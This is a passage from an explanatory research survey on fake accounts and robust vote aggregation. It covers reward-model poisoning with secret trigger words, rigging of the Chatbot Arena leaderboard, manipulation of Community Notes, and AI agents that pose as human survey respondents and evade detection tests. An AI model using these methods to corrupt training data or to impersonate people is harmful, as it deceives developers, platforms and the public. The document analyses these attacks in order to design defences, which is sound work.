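Acharya and colleagues used panels of three judges, drawn from 13 open models with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. The judges rated answers from three datasets, and the researchers compared the results with reference scores from people or from GPT-4. They measured the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the reference score in points. To simulate faults, they replaced each judge's scores for an answer with false ones at a fixed probability of up to 50%.

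One experiment on HelpSteer 2, a dataset with human scores from 0 to 4, replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with random extremes, so that each criterion got either a 0 or a 4. The geometric median of a three-judge panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for the mean of the same judges. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption, but this comparison favours any panel because a single judge's corrupted ratings aren't offset by other ratings. The comparison with the mean isolates the effect of the aggregation rule because both methods use the same judges.

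With no added faults, the geometric median gave slightly more error than the mean, by 0.9% in the median case and 6.4% at most. The mean was also slightly better when the false scores were the correct ones plus moderate random noise, since such errors tend to cancel out.

The geometric median's advantage depends on the kind of fault. When Acharya and colleagues replaced scores with zeros or reversed them, so that a 4 became a 0, the two rules stayed within 0.3 points of each other. They call this gap small, but the gap in the example with random extremes is only 0.27. Reversed scores resemble hostile votes more closely than the other faults do, so a more precise comparison for them would have been useful.

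Scores far outside the permitted range caused the largest errors. With 40% of ratings corrupted this way, the mean was off by 4,951 and the geometric median by 9.2. Neither result is usable on a scale from 0 to 4, but rejecting out-of-range scores would stop the attack without changing the aggregation rule.

Real faults were less common than the simulated ones. The judges gave unreadable answers 0.6% of the time on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on a multilingual dataset, though the smallest judge failed on a third of the multilingual prompts. Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median as a default but call a large test with naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

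The experiments corrupt existing judges without adding new ones, and each judge fails independently. At a fault rate of 30%, two or more of the three judges are faulty on only 22% of answers, but copies of a model would fail on the same answers.

A duplicated judge can be more dangerous under the geometric median than under the mean. Suppose two of the three judges are the same model and give identical scores. The geometric median minimizes the total distance to the judges' scores, so it equals the copies' score whatever the third judge reports. Under the mean, the copies have only two thirds of the influence. The geometric median protects a majority of judges against a minority, so it doesn't help when the copies are the majority.

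A larger panel is harder to capture in this way, but it may not judge any better. Acharya and colleagues found that a fourth judge added almost nothing to accuracy. The judges' scores had average correlations of 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, the dataset with GPT-4's scores. By the formula for effective votes in the first section, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.0 independent judges on HelpSteer 2 and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. A developer who chooses the cheapest accurate panel will therefore get one that a single duplicate can control.

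### Giving more weight to judges who agree

Majority voting treats a weak judge and a strong judge alike. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if judges make mistakes independently and there are two options, the best weight for a judge with accuracy x is

ln(x/(1 − x))

Judges who are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Copies break the assumption of independence. Two copies of the 80% judge would have a combined weight of 2.77 and outvote the 90% judge, although the second copy adds no information.

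Developers usually don't know how accurate the judges are, so Ai and colleagues also estimate how often each pair of judges agrees, based on the judges' answers to many questions. One of their methods, Inverse Surprising Popularity, counts the votes for an answer and subtracts the number expected if the other judges had answered differently. Two other methods estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and then apply the weights above.

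The experiments used panels of four models, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The first task was to predict which of two answers a reference judge preferred, the second was a multiple-choice exam, and the third was to predict which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest panel.

| Task | Majority vote | Best weighting method | Best single model |
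|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (UltraFeedback) | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| Exam (MMLU) | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The gains over majority voting are between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. They are larger on the questions where the models disagreed, the only ones where a voting rule can make a difference. On the exam, the best single model beat every combination, though a developer without the correct answers might not know which model that was.

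The method therefore improves on the ordinary rule when the judges are honest and distinct. But these experiments included no copied or hostile judges, and the formula rewards agreement.

Ai and colleagues give an example with two judges who are always right and two who guess at random. When the vote splits two against two, Inverse Surprising Popularity always chooses the accurate pair's answer. It can identify that pair because they always agree, while the guessers agree only half the time. Majority voting breaks the tie at random and is right 87.5% of the time overall.

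Two copies of one model also always agree. Suppose the panel has two copies of a model that guesses at random and two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time. When the copies oppose the two good judges, the formula scores the copies' answer +0.21 and the other answer −0.21. The copies win every tie, so the panel is right only 50% of the time. Majority voting with random tie-breaking would be right 65% of the time, and the two good judges alone would be right 80% of the time. The two methods that estimate accuracy from agreement make the same mistake, because they estimate the copies' accuracy at 100%.

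This result doesn't contradict the proofs, which assume that judges answer independently once the correct answer is fixed. An extended version allows for hard questions on which all judges do worse, but the judges must still answer each question independently. Bara's argument from the first section also applies here. Agreement may come from accuracy or from a shared source, and a developer can't tell which from the votes alone. The developer would have to remove copies before using these weights. Near-copies, such as two versions of the same model, could cause a milder form of the problem.

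### Performance with and without attacks

The table summarizes the main results. The first four rows show what happens to ordinary training, and the next two compare an ordinary rule with a robust one. The last two rows have no result under attack because the experiment did not include an attack.

| Test | Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr: 5% false labels with a secret word | Ordinary reward model, 7B | 73.3% accuracy with the word | 28.2% with the word |
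| Baumgärtner and colleagues: 1% added comparisons, SHP | Ordinary reward model | Prefers the attacker's answer 65% of the time | 90% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues: 4.6% added comparisons, HH-RLHF | Ordinary reward model | Prefers the attacker's answer 22% of the time | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues: 5% selected reversals | Ordinary RLHF | 63 tokens per answer | 86 tokens |
| Acharya and colleagues: 30% random extremes | Mean of three judges | Baseline | Error of about 1.45 |
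| Acharya and colleagues: 30% random extremes | Geometric median | Error up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% | Error of 1.18 |
| Ai and colleagues: preferences | Majority vote | 72.21% accuracy | – |
| Ai and colleagues: preferences | Weights based on agreement | 73.66% accuracy | – |

The percentages of false data in the first column aren't comparable with one another. A 30% rate for judges means independent faults in a panel that scores every answer three times, while a 5% rate for labels means coordinated votes in datasets with only one label per pair, where no other vote can correct a false one.

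### From false labels to fake accounts

All these attacks are measured in records or ratings, but a developer who limits accounts needs to know how many accounts an attacker must control. To reach Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold, an attacker would have to add about 2,240 false comparisons to 42,500 genuine ones. One account could supply them all if the platform set no limit on comparisons per account, but with a limit of 100, the attacker would need 23 accounts.

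Asking three random labelers about each pair and recording the majority verdict would also raise the threshold. If 5% of labelers are fake, they hold a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. They would have to make up about 13.5% of labelers to control 5% of the verdicts. The developer would pay for three times as many labels, and the recorded verdicts wouldn't show how divided the labelers were. Where honest labelers often disagree, the protection would be weaker than calculated here, because a single fake vote can decide a pair.

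The simulated attackers also never adapt to a defence. A fake labeler who knew about the limit of 100 comparisons could use them all on one topic. One who knew the developer used a geometric median could submit moderate, honest-looking scores instead of random extremes. Random errors are an easier test for a robust method because they rarely change which answer is ahead.

None of these experiments trains a language model under a false-name-proof rule or a rule that favours the status quo, and neither do the tests described in earlier sections. Mehestan's simulations had hostile accounts but no language model, the tests of proportional training had no fake voters, and Bara's agents shared documents without trying to mislead anyone.

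A direct test could simulate 1,000 labelers with known preferences and give one of them a growing number of extra accounts. That labeler would know the voting rule and vote strategically. Researchers could train one chatbot with each rule and measure how satisfied the 1,000 genuine labelers are with it. This would show how much satisfaction the robust rule loses when there are no extra accounts, and how many extra accounts it takes before the robust rule does better.

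## Evidence from live public voting systems

Three public websites already combine votes from accounts that almost anyone can open. Chatbot Arena ranks language models, Tournesol ranks YouTube videos, and X uses Community Notes to decide which corrections to show under posts. Researchers usually add simulated fake votes to the recorded ones and recalculate the results. They avoid casting fake votes on the sites themselves because that would distort the real results.

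### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Anyone can compare language models for free on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Each comparison is called a battle.

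Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, as a developer does for a reward model, but with one score per language model instead of one per answer. It rescales the scores into ratings so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their battles. With a lead of 10 points, it should win 51.4%.

### Attacks on recorded votes

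To vote for a particular model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, collected 50 answers to each test prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words used. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most of the models more than 95% of the time.

They then used about 1.7 million recorded votes to simulate an attacker who recognises the target model with 95% accuracy, votes for it whenever he recognises it, and otherwise doesn't vote. The attacker needed 381 votes to lift the lowest-ranked model from 129th to 125th place, and 3,127 to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first. Because there are so many models, the target appears in only about one battle in 65, so he had to request 24,000 battles in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

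Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed more fake votes largely because it had more genuine ones, 47,703 compared with 2,443 for the lowest-ranked model. The number of fake votes was equal to 6% of Claude's votes and 13% of the other model's.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can also raise a target model's ranking by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. Suppose the target has often beaten model C, and a rival ranked just above it has often beaten model B. A fake vote for C over B raises C's rating and lowers B's. The target's past wins over C then count for more, and the rival's past wins over B count for less.

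Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million recorded votes. They say that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's ranking, but the smallest number in their results table is 5,000. With 5,000 votes, an attacker raised a group of models with an average rank of 92nd by five places, compared with one place when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. With 20,000 votes, the rise was ten places. Higher-ranked models were harder to move. In another test on 22 models, many of them near the top, the average rise was two places.

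In these tests, the attacker knew the models' names. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, he had to guess them. He gained five places on average if he had the full voting record, and three if he had only the published ratings. Min and colleagues also tried their classifier on real answers from the Arena site. For each of three models, it correctly identified 22 to 30 of 30 answers, depending on the model and the prompts.

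*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler rule on about 100,000 recorded votes for 55 models. The attacker votes for the target if it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. The table compares the three studies. Its figures for Min and colleagues count votes in all battles, so they are more comparable with the number of battles in Huang and colleagues' study than with the number of votes.

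| Simulation | Fake votes | Battles requested | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, lowest-ranked model | 381 | 24,000 | 4 places |
| Huang and colleagues, fifth-ranked model | 3,127 | 206,000 | 4 places |
| Min and colleagues, average | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues, simple rule | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 15 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues, recalculating for every vote | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20 places |

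Fleisig and colleagues repeated their attacks on datasets between a quarter and twice the original size. The same percentage of fake votes produced about the same rise each time, so the number of fake votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of genuine votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, 25 times as many as the largest dataset they tested. If the pattern holds at that size, an attack that takes 2,000 fake votes in the original dataset would take about 100,000 in Arena's ranking.

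They also tested two attacks that need no dishonest votes, so a check for false votes would not catch them. The first, an example of the cloned-options problem, adds up to ten copies of a well-chosen competitor. It raised models by up to 15 places. The second adds genuine votes on prompts that suit the target. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the extra prompts were in Hungarian. Together, the two attacks raised one model by 45 places.

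In January 2025, Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. However, carefully disguised votes could have gone undetected.

### What the defences cost genuine voters

Huang and colleagues break down the price of an attack as follows:

total cost = accounts needed × price per account + battles × cost per battle + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account, and almost the whole cost is the $440 for the classifier. If the site allows 100 battles per account, the attack on first place requires 2,060 accounts, which would cost $206 at 10 cents each or $10,300 at $5 each. Requiring login through an email provider or phone company can therefore help a lot, but only if those accounts are expensive to obtain in bulk.

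Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they have to log in. They suggest basing the limit on how much genuine users take part, for example on the median. A limit at the median would restrict nearly half of those users, and the most active would lose the most votes.

The site could also ignore repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each battle. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for the attack on first place. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts that it hadn't seen in training, which would avoid most of this cost. A developer that wants to promote its own model could instead keep a log of the model's answers and use it to recognize them.

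Other defences look for suspicious votes. The table shows their effect on simulated attacks and the likely loss to genuine voters. Neither study measured how many genuine votes these defences discard.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that cast the same vote 100 times in a row | Removes 80% of the rise if the attacker always abstains when the target is absent; random votes avoid detection | Very few genuine votes |
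| Flag accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern | Catches the attacker only 20% of the time if about a fifth of his votes are normal | About 1% of typical users, and more of those with unusual tastes |
| Add random noise to the published ratings | Makes it harder for attackers to imitate normal votes | A less accurate ranking for everyone |
| Discard votes for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning | Reduces a ten-place rise to six or seven places | Every genuine vote for such a model |

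The last defence can badly distort the ratings. A 30% chance of winning corresponds to a rating gap of 147 points. If two models are slightly further apart than that, the filter discards every vote for the weaker one, which is nearly 30% of the genuine votes between them. The remaining votes all favour the stronger model, so they exaggerate the gap. A model whose rating is too low would also struggle to recover, because its wins against much higher-rated models wouldn't count. Lowering the cut-off to 10% would keep most of these votes, but with that cut-off the attacker gained nine or ten places.

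Fleisig and colleagues measured how a defence changes the ranking when there is no attack. To counter copied models, they gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models. Their preferred setting reduced the largest rise from 15 places to 8, although the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The new ranking had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.946 with the old one, which means about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models changed order. Nobody knows which order is better, so this measures how much the ranking changed but not how much accuracy was lost.

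Fleisig and colleagues adapt their defence from a voting rule used in Nauru, where first place earns one point, second place half a point and third place a third of a point. They cite studies of real elections in which insincere votes and extra candidates worked well under Kiribati's ordinary Borda count but seemed much less effective in Nauru.

Huang and colleagues reported that Arena had bot protection, voting limits and a way to detect malicious users, and that it was adding CAPTCHAs and login. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, mentions none of these measures, so it's unclear from the policy which are in force. Under the policy, Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, and it has logged changes to its method since July 2025. This lets outsiders check the ranking, but it also helps attackers, who gained more places in Min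 and colleagues' simulation when they had the voting record.

Arena also waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. This delay gives only modest protection. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally rated opponents, 100 fake wins raise its rating by about 32 points. The same 100 wins raise the rating of a model with 47,703 votes by less than one point. Arena may also show new models more often, which makes them easier for an attacker to find.

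### Tournesol

Tournesol, run by a Swiss association, asks its users which of two YouTube videos they would recommend more widely. Since September 2023 it has used Solidago, the system in which Hoang and colleagues limit both the effect of each account and the combined weight of untrusted ones. Solidago has six steps:

1. Assign trust. Users with a hard-to-obtain email address start at the maximum of 1, and someone who vouches for n people gives each of them 0.8/(5 + n) of their own trust.
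2. Assign voting rights. A user's weight on a video equals their trust or a small minimum, whichever is larger. Private votes count half, because outsiders can't check them.
3. Convert each user's comparisons into scores, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Put everyone's scores on a common scale. The reference group is the 100 most active users with a trust of at least 0.1.
5. Combine the scores for each video with a regularized quantile, which works like the regularized median but aims for the 20th percentile. A video therefore needs broad approval to do well.
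6. Convert the result to a scale from −100 to 100.

If a fully trusted user vouches for only one newcomer, the newcomer gets a trust score of 0.13. A newcomer without a suitable email address would need eight such vouches to reach full trust.

On a video that no trusted user has rated, untrusted accounts have a combined weight of at most 2. Since L is 0.1, their votes can move the score by at most 0.2, which Tournesol displays as 20. The same limit applies to genuine voters, so ten fully trusted users who love a video can't raise its displayed score above 71. By 2024, Tournesol had about 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so the average video appeared in 11 comparisons, some of them probably by the same person.

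Aiming for the 20th percentile makes it easier to lower a video's score than to raise it. Ignoring the pull towards zero, fake voters with 10% of the voting weight can raise the result to the 22nd percentile of genuine scores or lower it to the 11th. With slightly more than 20% of the weight, they can push it below every genuine score. A hostile group with full trust could therefore do considerable harm even as a small minority.

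In Hoang and colleagues' simulated attack, a small L apparently kept the final scores positively correlated with the true ones even when most users were untrustworthy. But in the simulation, everyone with a suitable email address was honest, and hostile users vouched only for one another. A real attacker would try to persuade a trusted user to vouch for him.

More than 10,000 people have actively used the system on Tournesol. Hoang and colleagues report that several active users welcomed it, but they do not independently measure the quality of its scores or document how it handled an attack. Tournesol shows that a public site can run these protections together, but the evidence that they work still comes from proofs and simulations.

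### Why Community Notes requires agreement across groups

On X, users can write a note that adds context to a misleading post, and other users rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X requires a note to have support from people who usually disagree with each other before publishing it. If a majority of raters were enough, a large political group or a network of fake accounts could publish whatever it liked.

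Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the method. It learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and fits this formula:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The last term accounts for support from people who share the note's viewpoint. X publishes a note only if the helpfulness term, which measures the remaining support, is above 0.40.

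In a simplified example, 90 raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 belong to the other, with a viewpoint of −1. The note's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, regardless of the camps' sizes. The example leaves out the overall average, the raters' generosity and the penalties that shrink the scores, so its numbers aren't comparable with the 0.40 threshold.

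| Ratings | Share of all raters who find the note helpful | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of each camp find it helpful | 60% | 0.60 |
| All 90 find it helpful, none of the 10 do | 90% | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 10 fakes in the larger camp who find it helpful | 91% | 0.50 |
| The same, but with the 10 fakes in the smaller camp | 91% | 0.75 |

Fake accounts have far more influence if they pose as members of the camp that doesn't already support the note, where they have fewer genuine raters to outweigh. They achieve nothing by joining the camp that already supports it.

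### Manufacturing agreement

Selvam and colleagues show how accounts can pose in this way. An attacker predicts a note's viewpoint from its text and rates it as someone with the desired viewpoint would. In their simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes, with target viewpoints spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The accounts reached positions from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers most of the range among real users. They could then all support the same note and appear to agree across political lines.

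The researchers used past data from X to estimate how many extra ratings would push a note over the threshold. Fewer than ten well-placed ratings would be enough for up to 10.7% of notes that had at least ten ratings and a below-median helpfulness score.

An attacker can sometimes help a note by rating it *unhelpful*. Suppose the existing raters are slightly left of centre and have mixed opinions of the note. If a fake account on the far left rates it unhelpful, the method estimates that the note appeals more to people further right. The note's predicted rating at the centre, which is its helpfulness score, may then rise.

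These results cover only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and waits for more ratings before it confirms a note's status. Selvam and colleagues say that X has since added protections against their attack. Several of these researchers work on Community Notes, so they have access to the system but also an interest in its reputation.

Coordinated raters can also suppress notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that fewer notes were published in a group targeted by bad raters, and that the filter meant to exclude such raters failed. The algorithm was more vulnerable when ordinary raters favoured their own side or were biased against the other. Genuine users can coordinate this attack without fake accounts.

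### Notes that never appear

Of 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, X had rated 7.9% as helpful and 4.0% as not helpful. The remaining 88.1% needed more ratings, so X didn't show them as helpful notes. Some had few raters, and the two sides disagreed on others.

Selvam and colleagues don't estimate how many of the unpublished notes were useful. If only one in ten was, the requirement and the shortage of raters together kept about 163,000 useful notes from being published, more than the 145,000 that X had rated helpful. A better estimate would require independent reviewers to judge a random sample of the unpublished notes.

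Waiting for agreement also takes time. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that notes arrived too slowly to reduce engagement with misinformation, but Selvam and colleagues cite later studies in which notes did reduce its spread. X can tolerate some missing notes because a post without a note is an ordinary post, while someone training a chatbot may have no equally harmless default.

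### From public votes to training data

Votes on a public site can become training data. Arena publishes some of its data and shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models there. A fake vote meant to promote one model could therefore also skew another model's training toward certain answers. None of these studies measured that effect.

The number of votes needed to change a ranking does not reliably predict the number needed to change a trained model. When two models 10 rating points apart swap places, someone who chooses the higher-ranked one loses very little, because voters prefer one to the other only 51.4% of the time. But training can greatly amplify an equally small preference if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak. The effect of false votes also depends on how they are distributed. A few thousand spread over many subjects might barely affect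 a reward model, while a few hundred on one rare subject could control its scores on that subject.

Some protections from public sites don't carry over either. Arena hides the models' names, which makes it harder to promote a particular model. This doesn't stop a labeler who wants answers to praise a product, because he can see which answer does so. The method behind Community Notes needs many people to rate the same notes, and each person to rate many notes. A labeling platform could arrange this, but it would have to collect several votes per pair. Feedback buttons usually don't provide this overlap, because people rate answers that nobody else has seen.

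The simulations also treat the recorded votes as genuine, although some may already be fake. They can estimate the damage from adding a given number of fake voters, but not how many a site already has. An operator could estimate that number by investigating a random sample of accounts, as Shahaf and colleagues suggest for setting a supermajority threshold. None of the studies of these three sites reports such a check.

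## How the threat and the stakes bear on the choice

None of the studies of public voting sites counted the fake votes already in the data, so a developer usually has to choose an aggregation rule without knowing how many Sybils to expect. The developer can still estimate who might attack, what an attack would cost them, and how much harm a wrong result would do.

### Describing the attacker

Four facts about an attacker affect the choice:

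- Number of accounts. To reverse a 55–45 majority, an attacker needs 11 fake votes per 100 genuine ones. An 80–20 majority takes 61.
- Cost per account, compared with what the result is worth to the attacker.
- Knowledge of the aggregation rule and of any tests for fake accounts.
- Aim. Some attackers want a particular result, some want to block a change, and some only want to be paid for voting.

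The direction of fake votes can matter more than their number. Suppose A leads B 55–45 among real voters, but AI agents cast 41% of all votes because each vote earns a fee. If the agents answer at random, A's share of all votes only falls from 55% to 53%, and A still wins. If they all run on one model that picks B, A's share falls to 32%, even though nobody set out to change the result.

### What a fake account costs

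Most websites send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that, in the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Verifying the 401 accounts that reverse the 5,200–4,800 vote would have cost about $104 with American numbers and $1,977 with Japanese ones.

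Some purchased verifications fail, which raises the price of each working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, because platforms block many virtual numbers. At a 21% success rate, a buyer who pays 26 cents per attempt, with no refunds, would spend $1.24 per working account.

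Prices also rose in the month before national elections, by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns increased demand. They found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another's election. A public consultation that accepts only local phone numbers might raise an attacker's costs, but those costs would still be low in the US or the UK.

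### AI agents posing as people

A fake account also has to vote convincingly. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes surveys while keeping a consistent persona. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have flipped the predicted outcome of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

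In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a survey platform without being caught. Platforms such as Prolific track participants over time and check their devices, so an agent would also need a believable history. They add that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking the result. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction also matters for AI training, because a labeling platform tracks the same worker for months, while an account may use a feedback button only once.

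Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often respondents behave like AI agents. They tried 12 tests on several agents and on 211 people in person, and kept the five that rarely flagged people but often caught agents. These included checks on typing rhythm, questions that are easier for a model than for a person, and instructions in transparent text that only an agent would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some who failed were probably people who looked up answers or pasted text.

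A study funded by Prolific found far fewer. Its detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study recruited only participants with high approval ratings, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the detector. Both studies found the problem was worst on Mechanical Turk, so the choice of platform probably matters a great deal.

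In Zhang and colleagues' study, the agents given no information about the tests failed every time. One designer, who knew the tests fully and could practise on the survey, built an agent that passed four of the five every time. The designer did not try to evade the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken web browsers' terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money with it, but an attacker who wants to change a chatbot doesn't need to make money. At $6.23 each, 401 votes would cost about $2,500, plus the price of the accounts.

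Real people can also use a model to choose their votes. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. An earlier version, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), cites a finding that up to 24% of crowd workers used language models after researchers had asked them not to. These workers are not Sybils, because each is one person with one account, so an identity check would pass them all. But if 240 of 1,000 labelers pasted their prompts into the same model, 240 votes would in effect come from that model.

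Other researchers think the emphasis on AI is misplaced. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes studies from 2018 to 2023 indicating that most Mechanical Turk accounts with poor data belonged to careless people. Most of that work predates capable AI agents. Careless votes are also a milder threat than coordinated ones, for the reason given in the 41% example.

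### Four ways to collect votes

These studies covered surveys, and none of them examined people who label data for AI training. The comparison below is therefore partly inference.

| Source of votes | Extra accounts | Knowledge of the rule | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted labelers | Few, if the contractor checks identity and pays into a named bank account | Low; they see only the pairs they receive | Extra pay for little work |
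| Open user feedback | Many, at cents to a few dollars each | Low at first, but attackers can watch how the model changes | Promote a product or view, or weaken a safeguard |
| Public consultation | Many, unless organisers invite people individually | High, because organisers usually publish the method | Win on one or two disputed principles |
| Panel of AI judges | Unlimited copies, but the developer chooses them | Usually irrelevant | None; duplication is mostly accidental |

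Contracted labelers earn a fee per vote, so the developer needs to check the quality of their work and limit each account's share of the labels. Open feedback is the easiest to flood, especially on rare topics. A consultation gives attackers a clear target and a published rule, so it is the best candidate for a supermajority requirement or random invitations. When the judges on a panel are models, the developer can look up which ones are copies.

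### When a lottery beats a majority vote

Suppose 55% of genuine voters prefer A and 45% prefer B. A developer could use majority rule or a proportional lottery (the random dictatorship described earlier), which chooses each option with probability equal to its share of the votes. In an attack, someone adds just enough fake votes for B to reverse the majority. The table shows social welfare, counting 1 for each genuine voter who gets their preferred answer.

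| Genuine split | Fakes per 100 genuine voters | Majority, no attack | Majority, attack | Lottery, no attack | Lottery, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 80–20 | 61 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

With a 55–45 split, the lottery's clean cost is 0.55 − 0.505 = 0.045. Under attack it does better than majority rule by about 0.05. The lottery has the higher expected welfare only if the probability of an attack exceeds

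clean cost / (clean cost + advantage under attack)

This comes to about 48%. For the 80–20 split, the lottery loses 0.12 without an attack and gains 0.30 under attack, so the figure is about 29%. A successful attack is also less likely at this split, because the attacker needs 61 fakes per 100 genuine voters instead of 11, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily make a better case for the lottery.

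The comparison favours the lottery because it assumes an attacker with barely enough fake accounts to flip the majority vote. With 5 fakes per 100 real voters at 55–45, majority rule loses nothing, while the lottery still shifts towards B. With 100 fakes per 100 real voters, majority rule does no worse than with 11, but the lottery's welfare falls to 0.48 and the break-even probability rises to 62%. The choice of rule may also affect whether anyone attacks. Adding 20 fakes to an 80–20 vote gains an attacker nothing under majority rule, but would raise B's share in a lottery from 20% to 33%.

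### When one result does much more harm

So far the two answers have differed only in how many people like them. Suppose instead that B helps users commit fraud, so it harms people who never voted. On the same scale, choosing B over A now loses 10 instead of 0.1. The split is again 55–45, with a 10% chance that an attacker adds 11 fake voters per 100.

| Rule | Chance of B, no attack | Chance of B, attack | Expected loss if B costs 0.1 | Expected loss if B costs 10 |
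|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0% | 100% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Lottery | 45% | 50.5% | 0.046 | 4.6 |
| 60% supermajority, A already in place | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% supermajority, B already in place | 100% | 100% | 0.100 | 10 |

The heavier loss doesn't change the 48% break-even point between majority and lottery, because it multiplies both losses by 100. But it makes a third rule, a 60% supermajority, much more valuable. If A is already in place, this rule avoids B in both cases, and an attacker would need 38 fakes per 100 to get past it. The last row shows the danger of using a supermajority when the status quo is the wrong option.

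A lottery looks even worse if a single harmful answer can do most of the damage. A model that follows the lottery draws again for every user, so if B has a 45% chance in each draw, the chance of at least one B in ten answers is 99.7%. The damage is then almost certain even without fake votes, whereas under majority rule it happens only if an attack succeeds.

A proportional lottery also gives some weight to answers that only Sybils want. If there are 11 fakes per 100 real voters and they all support a third answer, C, which explains how to make a weapon, the lottery picks C 9.9% of the time. If picking C lowers welfare by 10, the expected loss is about 1, which is more than the vote could have gained by pleasing every voter.

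For results like C, a developer can also give a small group of people with verified identities a veto, which lets them rule out an answer however many real or fake votes it gets. Open accounts must not have this power, or one fake could block everything. Even the verified holders may block answers that people need. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, give a related reason for such limits that doesn't depend on fake voters. When developers add several goals into one score, enough helpfulness can make up for a severe breach of safety. They argue that an answer should have to meet the most serious requirements before anything else counts.

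### Checking identities instead

A robust rule limits the influence of fake voters who get in. The alternative is to keep them out. Proof-of-personhood methods give each human being exactly one vote, and a personhood credential is a digital certificate that does this without revealing the holder's name. An issuer checks a person once, for instance with a passport or an iris scan, and gives them a secret key. Their device combines the key with a website's name to produce a code. The same person always gets the same code on one site, so the site can detect a second account, but two sites can't match their codes to find out who visited both.

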